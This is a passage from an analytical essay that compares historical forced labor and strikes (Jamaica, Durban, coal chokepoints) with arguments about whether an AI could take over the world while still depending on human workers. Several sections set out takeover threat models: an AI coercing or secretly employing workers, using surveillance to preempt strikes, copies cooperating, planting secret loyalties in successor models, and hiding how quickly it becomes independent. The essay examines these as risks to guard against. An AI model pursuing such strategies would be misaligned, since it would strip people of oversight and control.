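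A week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. The Economic History Society attributes the vote to the revolt and to Parliament's wish to prevent another. But abolitionists had been campaigning since the 1780s, and an electoral reform in 1832 had removed many of the seats that the planters' allies held. The abolitionists also gained support after white Jamaicans destroyed chapels and persecuted missionaries, some of whom went to Britain to speak against slavery. A missionary memoir, which Haigh (2020) calls hagiographical, gave much of the credit for abolition to the resulting outrage.

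Sharpe's revolt probably brought abolition forward rather than causing it by itself. His followers could not outlast the planters, but the planters relied on British troops, and a Parliament that expected more revolts had less reason to keep paying for those troops. Parliament still favored the slave owners, giving them £20 million in compensation and making most of the people they had owned keep working for them without pay for much of the week until 1838.

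### Durban and legal unions in South Africa

South Africa's black workers had been striking for decades, usually without much success. Around 1918, 152 men who emptied Johannesburg's toilet buckets stopped work to ask for sixpence more a day. A magistrate sentenced them to two months in prison, where they had to do the same job under armed guard. In 1946 more than 70,000 miners struck. The police broke the strike in four days, and nine miners died. In *The Durban Strikes 1973*, a study based on press reports and interviews, Turner (1974) blames such defeats on state repression and the large number of unemployed people who could replace unskilled workers.

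On January 9, 1973, about 2,000 workers walked out of a brick factory in Durban. By March, strikes had spread to more than 150 firms, and estimates of the number of strikers range from 60,000 to 100,000. Strikes by African workers were illegal, and no union had called these strikes. People could see crowds outside neighboring factories and talk to strikers on the way home. Many strikers refused to elect a negotiating committee because they expected employers to punish its members, and this also left the police with few leaders to arrest.

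The government ordered no mass arrests. Turner thought they would have created a very dangerous situation. They would also have been expensive for employers, who could no longer easily replace everyone. At one large textile mill, only 11 percent of the weekly-paid workers had unskilled jobs such as carrying. Most of the others ran machines and needed up to a month's training and several months' experience to work at full speed.

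The strikers were still too poor to hold out for long. One employer told his workers, "You can only strike for one or two days." He refused to raise their pay, and they went back. Most strikers won something, usually an extra 1.50 to 2.50 rand a week. Many had asked for a wage of 20 rand, and most people Turner's team interviewed earned between 12 and 18. In that small, unrepresentative sample of 95 people, 70 percent thought workers would strike again if they were dissatisfied.

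Manufacturers increasingly needed settled, trained workers. Migrants on yearly contracts suited mines, which needed cheap manual labor, better than factories, which had to train their workers. EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* explains that a shortage of white workers led firms to hire black people for semiskilled and even skilled jobs. Lichtenstein (2017), in *'We do not think that the Bantu is ready for labour unions'*, adds that low productivity made it hard for manufacturers to compete abroad, while low wages left few people at home able to buy their goods.

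The government first tried to avoid unions by promoting factory committees, on which the employer could appoint half the members. Workers turned some of these committees into the beginnings of unions. In 1979 a government commission under Nicolas Wiehahn recommended letting black workers join registered unions and ending the rules that reserved skilled jobs for white people. Black unions became legal that year.

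Many officials wanted the new law to bring the unions under control. The head of the steel employers' association testified that he was willing to accept both national bargaining with unions and committees inside factories, because he could "play the one off against the other" (Alex Lichtenstein, *We feel that our strength is on the factory floor*, 2020). But the unions used their legal status to grow, and in 1985 many of them formed a federation that helped lead the fight against apartheid. Black South Africans won the vote in 1994, after years of strikes, township revolts and foreign sanctions.

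### Coal, oil and chokepoints

Durban's strikers had leverage because there were so many of them, but a much smaller group of workers can stop an economy at a chokepoint. In *Carbon democracy*, an article he expanded into a book in 2011, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal helped workers in Europe and North America win democratic rights because they could cut off its supply.

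Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017) summarizes Mitchell's reasoning. Coal needed workers at every stage, from the mine to the train to the furnace. Miners could talk and plan underground because managers seldom watched them there. Coal traveled along fixed railway lines, so if a city was supplied by a single line, a few dozen railwaymen could cut off what thousands of miners had dug. Truthout's *How coal brought us democracy and oil ended it* quotes Mitchell's figure that American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries between 1881 and 1905.

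Oil needed fewer workers, and most of them worked above ground, where managers could see them. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labor of moving it, and a tanker could go to another port if dockers went on strike. *Fueling the neoliberal turn* (Smith-Nonini and Nonini, 2014) describes Mitchell's further point that oil companies took over the power workers once had to restrict supply.

Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy from 1911, saw strikes as a reason to move its ships from coal to oil, according to Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017). Oil also made ships faster and easier to refuel, so he would have had good reasons to switch even without the miners' strikes. But his decision shows that when workers can cut off a supply, a ruler can respond by finding a substitute.

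Mitchell gives too much weight to the type of fuel. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers stopped their country's oil exports and helped bring down the shah. British coal miners struck for almost a year in 1984 and 1985 and lost, largely because the government had stockpiled coal and many miners kept working. Coal also powered Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa without bringing democracy to either.

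### What withdrawing labor added

| | Haiti | American South | Jamaica | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ally or war | War between France, Spain and Britain | Union army | British abolitionists | No war in 1973; later foreign sanctions |
| Split among rulers | Royalists and republicans; white people and free people of color | North and South | Parliament and planters | Reformers and white unions |
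| Means of communication | Meetings of trusted slaves | Word of mouth as the army advanced | Prayer meetings | Factory gates, buses and newspapers |
| Chokepoint | None; rebels burned fields and mills | None that slaves used | None, but the harvest was about to begin | None for most strikers |
| Substitute workers | Africans, when slave ships could reach the colony | Few, with so many white men in the army | Few; Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807 | Many for unskilled jobs, fewer for machine work |

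Haiti's slaves won their freedom mainly by fighting. If they had only stopped working, French soldiers could probably have forced most of them back. Their labor mattered because the colony was worth little without it, but the rival empires needed them even more as soldiers. American slaves worked for the Union army, which was defeating their owners. In Jamaica, the strike turned into a revolt almost at once, so the effect of the strike cannot be separated from the effect of the fear that the revolt caused in London.

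The Durban strikes are the clearest case of workers gaining something solely by withdrawing their labor, but they left the rulers in power, as did the Copenhagen strike of 1944. In Haiti and the American South, slavery ended because armies defeated the people who wanted to keep it.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Historians have written a great deal about Sparta and American slavery partly because they lasted. This focus on long-lived systems can make control look more secure than it was. Suppose 100 ruling groups depend on forced labor, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing control in any year. After a century, only about 13 will still be in control. Someone who studied those 13 might look for the reason they lasted, although they faced the same risk as the other 87 and survived by luck.

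A list of well-known slave revolts would make success look far more common than it was. Haiti's revolt is famous because it was so unusual. Turner reproduces official counts that add up to 420 strikes by African workers in South Africa between 1955 and 1960, involving about 35,000 people, but few readers will have heard of any of them.

A fair sample would include every ruling group in some region and period that depended on coerced workers, even those that lasted only a few years. Researchers would choose the groups without looking at how they ended. For each year, they would record how easily the rulers could replace workers, whether workers went on strike or took up arms, and whether the rulers were at war or divided. They could compare years with and without a strike while holding the other conditions roughly equal. They would also need to count concessions short of freedom.

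Cases without open resistance would be the hardest to find. During the Durban strikes, many firms whose workers had not stopped work raised wages to avoid trouble. A list of strikes would leave those workers out, although the threat of a strike had probably won them the raise.

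## The argument about AI, tested premise by premise

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She thought they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. So she didn't want safety measures to wait until AI could obviously do without people.

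In her debate with Lee, Cotra imagined such a world, in which an AI population relies on a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They wear head cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do, so none of them has to understand how a chip factory runs. Lee thought the number would be more like tens of millions, because the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one percent of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. But he agreed that, if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He didn't think people would put up with it, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

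Helots and slaves put up with much worse, mostly because each expected to suffer if they refused alone. The earpiece would also weaken a worker's position, because an AI could almost immediately replace someone who only follows spoken instructions, much as German firms replaced unskilled prisoners.

Lee's hope depends on whether workers would know there was something to refuse, could refuse together, and could hold out.

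### Refusing together

Heninger answered, in his post for AI Impacts, that an AI would struggle to win over everyone with the skills it needed, since they are spread across the world and may have very different politics. He is probably right about persuasion, but rulers who depended on forced labor only had to prevent workers from refusing together. Most cane cutters in Jamaica never agreed to the work, and planters could punish refusers individually. An AI would likewise need technicians to keep coming to work, which most of them already do for the pay. Being spread across the world would also make it hard for workers to strike together, since a machine operator in Taiwan and a miner in Chile have no common union and probably no common language.

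Heninger's argument is stronger for small groups at a chokepoint. Only a few firms can do certain steps in making advanced chips, so the staff of one firm might be able to stop production alone, and they can at least talk to each other. But an AI would find a small group easier to buy off or threaten. Cotra told Lee that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors start to matter a great deal.

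Suppose 10,000 people can do a certain job. If an AI needs 9,000 of them, a strike by 1,001 leaves it short. If automation cuts the number it needs to 500, at least 9,501 people have to strike to leave it short, because it can carry on with the help of one in twenty.

In 2023 a listener to the podcast Bankless asked how an AI could do anything in the physical world without someone acting for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, that many people would cheerfully line up to help, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already had supporters. He thought an AI would find people far too slow and would use them only until it had built very small automated factories of its own design. This could happen without the wider world hearing about it.

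Lee doubts that an AI could invent such technology quickly, but Yudkowsky's point about willing helpers doesn't depend on that. Britain governed India largely through Indians it paid. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator. They therefore agree with Heninger that the need would exist, but disagree about how much it would protect people.

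### Knowing what there is to refuse

Slaves in Jamaica knew who owned them, but a technician who maintained the power supply for an AI seeking control might see only a normal employer, with a manager, a payroll office and decent wages. Occupied France offers a rough parallel. A French company paid the workers who built trucks for the German army, and the work seemed much like any other job, though they could at least guess who the trucks were for. Workers who don't know they are serving an AI have no reason to discuss a strike against it with their colleagues.

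*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will willingly hand over the power grid and the financial system to an AI, so it would not have to seize them. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and Soares leads it, but the institute publishes such essays as their authors' own opinions. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the AI. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Companies give the most work to the best system they can get, so the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy.

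*Takeover Not Required* doubts that people could agree to switch AI off. It asks readers to imagine that researchers discover a threat to humanity that could be ended by shutting down the internet for three days. There is no authority that every major government and political party would believe. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* raises the same difficulty by asking who "we" are and how we would agree.

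The Edison story is weak evidence, because honoring an inventor is a poor reason to risk anyone's life. The essay concedes this but argues that people act together against a threat only if they all believe in it. That claim is too strong. In the spring of 2020, governments around the world closed schools and businesses within weeks because of a virus, at enormous cost, although many people disputed the danger. But hospitals were filling up at the time, and an AI that was quietly gaining control might produce no such evidence until it was too late to act.

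Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks people would be more alert to the dangers of superintelligence than Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume. In their book's fictional takeover, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years without anyone suspecting the AI, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, scams and other disruptions may well have alarmed people long before then.

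People would probably be suspicious of AI, as he says. But a technician who distrusts AI in general still has to decide whether to carry out a particular repair today, without knowing whether colleagues are suspicious too. The slaves who rebelled in Saint-Domingue already knew they were enslaved and could discuss what to do about it.

### Who would suffer first

If the workers knew what was happening and all refused to work on the same day, power-station workers would have far more immediate leverage than cane cutters did, since data centers can't run for long without electricity. But cities can't either, because the same grid runs water pumps, refrigerators and card payments. According to MIRI's essay, a 29-hour blackout in 2003 affected some 50 million people and may have killed as many as 90, and about 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021.

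Suppose data centers have enough generator fuel for ten days and a city has enough food for three. If workers shut down the whole grid, people will go hungry for a week before the AI loses power. The Dutch railway strike of 1944 had a similar problem, because Dutch cities needed the trains more than the German army did. If workers can cut off only the data centers, the city keeps its power and the AI stops after ten days. The strikers' chances depend a good deal on whether they can separate the AI's supplies from everyone else's.

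A strike by workers who make chips would take much longer to have an effect. If processors last six years and those in use are of evenly mixed ages, a sixth would wear out each year, so two-thirds would still be running two years into a strike. The strike would affect an AI sooner if it wanted to expand, but the strikers would need some other income for years.

Even a strike that stopped only the data centers would hurt people who relied on the AI. *Takeover Not Required* describes a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then adopts AI and saves 200. If it later gives up the AI, it returns to a level that everyone recently accepted, but 100 patients a week die whom it could have saved. With each better system, giving up the AI would mean more deaths. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a more sinister version from the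 book's story, in which people turn to the AI to cure cancers that it secretly caused.

In Emerson's terms, people would grow more dependent on the AI while it grew less dependent on them. Their dependence is partly a choice, as Germany's reliance on foreign workers was. A hospital could have its staff regularly practice working without AI, much as a village could store grain before a strike. But the hospital would have to pay for this every year, and *Takeover Not Required* gives good reasons to expect competitors to skip the expense.

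### Useful people and free people

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would want to keep people around because they are useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, they write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." In chess, a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. And if an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do.

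This argument is mainly about what happens once AI no longer needs people, but it also matters before then, because people can be useful without being free. Sparta needed the helots to farm, and could not have collected as much barley from them if they had been free. Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that people have a reason to keep cows alive because cows turn grass into meat, which people can't yet do themselves. He was explaining why he expects an AI to do without us eventually, but his example also shows that a creature may have little say even when it is needed.

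*We don't trade with ants*, from AI Impacts, is more hopeful. Ants could do useful jobs for people, but we can't explain to them what we want or offer to pay them. An AI will be able to talk to us, and we may stay useful to it in some niches for a while even after it becomes very powerful, so it might trade with us rather than ignore us. But planters could also talk to their slaves, and mostly used that ability to give orders. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that whether an AI traded with people or coerced them would depend on how easily it could use force and how else people could support themselves.

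### Whether being needed has made rulers treat people better

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw a more favorable lesson from history, though they worry about the future. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people's work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labor, which gives workers money to spend and companies a reason to make what workers want. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the historian Charles Tilly thought this need helped make them more responsive. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, though even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order.

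Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence if AI does all this work, even without any AI trying to seize power. The new rulers could also be human. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that even the worst systems of the past relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The history of forced labor offers little support for this. Planters in Saint-Domingue worked people to death for decades and bought others to replace them. The Spartans held Messenia and its helots for about three centuries, then lost them to a Theban army. The claim is also hard to disprove, because "eventually" can mean any length of time.

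The evidence is much stronger for a weaker claim, that needing people can affect how rulers treat them. Germany kept more Soviet workers alive once it wanted their labor, and employers in Durban raised wages to avoid strikes. But need could also make treatment worse, as when Estonian landlords demanded more from their serfs after a plague. Workers often gained most when rulers needed something that was hard to get by force alone. Sparta freed helots who fought for it, and factory employers in Durban had to bargain with people who had learned to run the machines. But workers who won concessions seldom gained any say in who governed.

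These cases show that being needed doesn't guarantee freedom. The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* could still hold, because being needed may be one of several things people require to keep a say, and losing it could leave them worse off.

Lower demand for their labor helped former slaves in the Virgin Islands, who had land to live on, but hurt the rice workers of Sedaka, most of whom had little or no land. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would put most people in the position of the rice workers.

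A common answer is that governments could pay everyone a basic income, which *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* lists as part of the standard solution to unemployment caused by AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would reverse the leverage between citizens and the state. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive and cooperate. If citizens live on government payments instead, the government can threaten to stop paying them.

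### Taking control and keeping it

Most of the rulers in these cases already had an army when they began to rely on forced labor. Their history is therefore much better evidence about how a powerful group keeps control than about whether an AI could take it. An AI would start in a world where people own the data centers and command the soldiers.

Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies could improve their security and watch their systems more closely. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and some of them might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people won't be able to steer those agents reliably either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that people may not need to align the agents perfectly to prevent this.

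Yudkowsky and Soares also say, in *Resources for Part II*, that their takeover story isn't a prediction. Any one detailed path is unlikely because the chances of its steps multiply. Ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance of working will all work only about 11 percent of the time. They think many other paths lead to the same result, so an implausible step in one story doesn't refute their argument. But the existence of many paths doesn't show that any of them is likely to succeed, and the history of Sparta or American slavery can't show that either.

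If AI systems did compete with each other, people might benefit as the slaves of Saint-Domingue did when France and Spain both needed soldiers and offered them freedom. That would require the AI systems to need human help badly enough to bid for it, and people to be able to make them keep their promises afterward.

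## Where the comparison with an AI breaks down

Most slaveholders ruled people who already had no guns, no vote and no safe way to send messages to other towns. People today have armies, governments and telephones, and an AI would first have to take these away or persuade people to hand them over. This is probably the most important difference in people's favor, but it may not last.

### Soldiers and guards

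*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, warns that competition could rush armies into using robots that fully replace soldiers. Someone who hacked those robots could attempt a coup without any soldier's consent. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so controlling a small part of an army might be enough.

Until such robots exist, an AI has no armed class of its own. Planters could call on a white militia, but every guard or police officer who worked for an AI would be one of the people it was trying to rule. This can be dangerous, as the British found when their Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857. But other Indian soldiers helped the British defeat the mutiny, and African sentries enforced the rubber quotas in the Congo, so rulers can find enforcers among the ruled. Those rulers also had European officers and troops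 to fall back on, and an AI would have nothing similar.

Like Sharp, Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. AI workers loyal to one person could end that reliance. A leader could use them to break a strike by replacing the strikers, and later to replace his own supporters.

The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. It assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts and can run robots as capable as soldiers and manual workers. A human leader might be the greater danger at first, because he could already command an army while AI made his workers unnecessary. An AI with hidden goals could also help such a leader take power and then take it from him.

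### Skilled work at a few sites

Almost any healthy adult could cut sugar cane, and thousands of estates grew it. Advanced chips come from a few factories, whose engineers have knowledge that nobody has written down. If Fenoaltea is right that fear makes people work hard but not carefully, it would be difficult to force these engineers to do their work well. Lee suggested in his debate with Cotra that chip factories have probably automated most of their routine jobs already. They still need people who know how to fix particular machines.

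Rulers have sometimes obtained skilled work from prisoners. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while under arrest, in a prison office where engineers got better food than other prisoners and could hope for release. So force can work on skilled people if a ruler adds rewards. An AI would find it easier to pay them well. That should mean good treatment for engineers, but it gives less reason to expect that they would use their position at a chokepoint to stop an AI from taking control.

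### Watching every worker

Germany used about one person for every 15 to 19 foreign workers to run its forced labor system. At that rate, an AI that relied on 10 million workers would need about 600,000 people to supervise them, and any of those people might betray it. Cameras and software could greatly reduce the number of supervisors.

The best evidence on what such technology can do comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts to find the facial-recognition systems that police and other security agencies had bought.

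They could not simply compare places that had bought more of the technology with places that had bought less, because local governments bought more after unrest. Instead, they used the weather:

1. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether a particular area has unrest too. Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measures to predict how much unrest each area would have in each quarter.
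2. They then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition.

Weather had about a quarter less effect in areas where security agencies' past purchases of AI were one standard deviation above average, so a stormy season that would have added 20 incidents in an average area would have added about 15 there. The effect fell by about half where the agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

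The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They also found that one year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. An AI with no soldiers of its own would benefit from needing fewer human enforcers.

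*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reached similar conclusions with different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 meters, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets police find organizers before a protest grows. In Granovetter's model, this means police can remove the person who would have acted first and led others to join.

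Software can watch the enforcers as well. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on the "grid workers" who check on households and settle disputes in Chinese neighborhoods. Many now carry phones that track their location, and they must send live photos to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang's team found that protests fell in cities that began monitoring grid workers this way. If an AI could do the same, it would depend less on its enforcers' loyalty, though it would still need someone to punish those who shirked.

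The Chinese government still uses a great many people to act on what it learns. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) found that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more neighborhood agents, but that more cameras had no such effect. The agents know what residents want and fear, so they can reassure some and threaten others. Many neighborhoods score agents out of ten each month and deduct two to five points if they let a complaint grow into a protest. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that other governments can buy Chinese equipment but will not get the same results without the Communist Party's organization. An AI could probably do much of the talking, but it would need people to knock on doors and make arrests.

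People also get used to surveillance. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) examines two Chinese surveillance projects that happened to start around the time of national surveys. People complied more when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they reconsidered the risks, and adding more surveillance did not restore it. The same researchers ran survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, and the results suggest that intrusive monitoring can backfire once people know its purpose is control (*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, 2025). An AI would therefore have a reason to present monitoring as a safety measure.

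Surveillance has changed how people protest as well as whether they do. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which people who thought the state was watching them were less willing to express political views. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) describes how protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia have adapted by hiding their identities and splitting into smaller groups. These tactics allow protests to continue, but people who hide from each other will find it harder to organize a general strike.

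Cheap surveillance greatly helps any ruler who can already punish people. The Chinese studies all concern a government with police, courts and prisons. An AI that knew who was planning a strike but could not arrest or dismiss anyone would gain much less from it.

### Many copies and no heir

Masters often weakened their own control by competing with each other, as the French and Spanish did in Saint-Domingue. Copies of one AI system might have the same goals and no reason to compete.

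An AI could be copied a very large number of times. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, one company could run between a million and 10 billion of them, working day and night.

Whether these copies would cooperate is less certain. Copies working for rival companies would have different instructions and information, and might work against each other. Copies would also share weaknesses, while slaveholders' weaknesses varied from person to person. If people found a way to trick one copy into revealing its plans, the same trick would probably work on the others.

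Human rulers also die, and a disputed succession can help rebels, as it helped Pugachev. Davidson and colleagues fear that a ruler could use AI systems to pursue the same goals indefinitely, long after a human dictator would have died.

But companies keep replacing their AI systems with better ones, so an AI that wanted to hold power would have to make sure its successors shared its goals. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company's chief executive might tell one generation of AI to build a secret loyalty into the next. An AI might do the same for itself. If it couldn't do so reliably, it would face a succession crisis with every new model, far more often than the tsars did.

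### Promises made while people are needed

A planter's grandchildren usually needed field hands as much as he had, while an AI might need fewer people every year. Human employers have also come to need fewer workers, as the rich farmers of Sedaka did when combine harvesters arrived. But an AI could help design the machines that replaced its workers, so its need for them might fall much faster.

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that factories could make robots with bodies as good as human ones, and that production doubled every year. If they made 1,000 in the first year, they would make about a million in the eleventh. Lee agreed that manufacturing can be predictable once it gets going, but thought the time needed to make robots reliable was much harder to predict. Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much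 more useful, so an AI might stop needing people with little warning.

An AI that still needed people might offer them a generous deal, but it might not keep its word later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

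*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how a rapid shift in power can create the same difficulty. Suppose people and an AI share an output of 100 in each of two periods. The AI needs workers in the first period but has robots by the second. If the two sides fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the damage reduces output to 80 a period. People have a 90 percent chance of winning in the first period and a 10 percent chance in the second.

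If people fight at once, they can expect 0.9 × (80 + 80) = 144 over the two periods, and the AI can expect 16. If the AI instead offered them 75 in each period to keep the peace, they would get 150 and the AI would get 50, so both would be better off.

In the second period, however, the AI can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a fight. It will no longer settle for the 25 it agreed to, so people can't count on getting more than 28. Even if the AI gave them the whole output of the first period, they would get at most 128 in total.

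| | First period | Second period | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fight at once | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| The AI keeps its promise | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| The most people can count on without fighting | 100 | 28 | 128 |

People therefore do better by fighting at once, although both sides would prefer a deal that the AI could not break. Leaving out the lower value that people may place on future gains, Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is:

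rising side's later expected gain from fighting − its gain from fighting now > total output − what both sides together expect from fighting now

In the example, the left side is 72 − 16 = 56 and the right side is 200 − (16 + 144) = 40, so bargaining fails. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, it could expect 48 from a later fight. The left side would then be 32, below the right side's 40, and people could count on up to 152 by keeping the peace. The slow loss of leverage that Lee expects leaves more room for a lasting bargain than the faster loss that Cotra expects.

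The model assumes that people can see the change coming and act together. If they can't, they may accept the promise or do nothing, and an AI would have a good reason to hide how quickly it was becoming independent. The model also assumes that the AI cares only about its share. An AI that sincerely wanted to keep its promises would not have this problem, but people would need a way to check its sincerity while they could still act. Governments could act as Fearon's sheriff as long as they were stronger than the AI.

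This is a good reason to doubt that concessions won while an AI needed workers would last. It is also a reason for people to use their leverage to secure something more durable than a promise before robots can do their work.

### People as the aristocracy

Some writers reverse the comparison, so that people would own the machines and live off the work of AI, much as nobles lived off their tenants. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that this position would not be secure. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled politics. Within a century or two, they had lost most or all of their importance.

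Beren's explanation is that the aristocrats didn't understand the sources of the new wealth well. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on. But he had little idea what a factory on the same field might earn, so the factory owner kept much of the gain. Aristocrats who invested in new businesses depended on managers who knew far more about those businesses than they did. People who owned companies run by AI would have the same problem, and might lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

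Even small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners keep 99 percent of their share in each round of growth, they will own about half of everything after 69 rounds. If they keep only 50 percent, they will own less than 1 percent after seven. Beren thinks they would probably keep less than 50 percent per round. People might still live very well, because a small share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money.

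This supports the idea that a ruling group can lose power peacefully, without its workers rebelling. But the people who overtook the aristocrats could own property and sign contracts. An AI can gain in the same way only if it can keep what it earns; otherwise, the money goes to its owner. In this respect an AI is more like the serfs at Voshchazhnikovo, who had to buy land in their owner's name. Beren accepts that there is little economic reason to build AI systems that act independently of people, and wants people to prevent such systems from supporting themselves.

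Other writers expect the owners of capital to become more secure. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, suggests that AI could create a more stable world, without the shocks that broke up past fortunes. In that case, he thinks, a steep worldwide tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also argues that AI that replaces labor will entrench those who already have power and give them less reason to care about everyone else. If Trammell is right, a few people might remain aristocrats, but most people own too little capital to be among them.

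Masters often kept control of their slaves for generations, but this offers limited reassurance to people who hope to control AI. Slaves were no more capable than their masters, and nobody could make a million copies of one of them. Controls that worked on slaves could fail against AI systems that understood those controls better than the people who designed them.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* observes that eighteenth-century aristocrats could in theory have tried to stop industrialization to protect their influence. People could try to stop the development of independent AI for the same reason. But Beren notes that countries where aristocrats kept control tended to stay poor and lose out to those that industrialized, so a country that held back on its own might fall behind in the same way.
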